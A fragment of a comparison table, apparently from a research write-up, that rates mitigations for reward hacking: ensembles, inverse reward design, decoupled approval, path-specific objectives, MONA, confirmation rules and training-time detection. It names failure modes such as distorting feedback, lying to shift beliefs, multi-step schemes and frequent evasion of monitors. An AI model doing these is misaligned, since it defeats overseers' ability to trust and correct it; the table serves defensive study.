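| Ensembles and cautious scores | Errors on unusual replies | No, if the models share the error | Loses good unusual replies | Limited; tests on maths and reasoning |
| Inverse reward design | Goals missing from the score | If the right goal is on the list | Caution where goals conflict | Weak for large networks |
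| Decoupled approval | Actions that distort feedback | Only if the approver sees the error | Small in the test | Proof; one main game, simulated approval |
| Path-specific objectives | Influence on beliefs and wishes | Removes the gain from lying | No credit for honest persuasion | Mainly theoretical |
| MONA | Schemes of several steps | Only if the supervisor sees the error | Loses good plans nobody understands | Three small experiments |
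| Fixed rule on confirmations | One named act | Yes | Very small | Follows from the design |
| Route to a human | Guests who can't get help | No, but helps once she finds out | Staff time | Argument only |
| Detection during training | Hacking that a monitor can recognise | Often, if it sees the tool's output | Small to moderate | Promising; a small model and frequent evasion |
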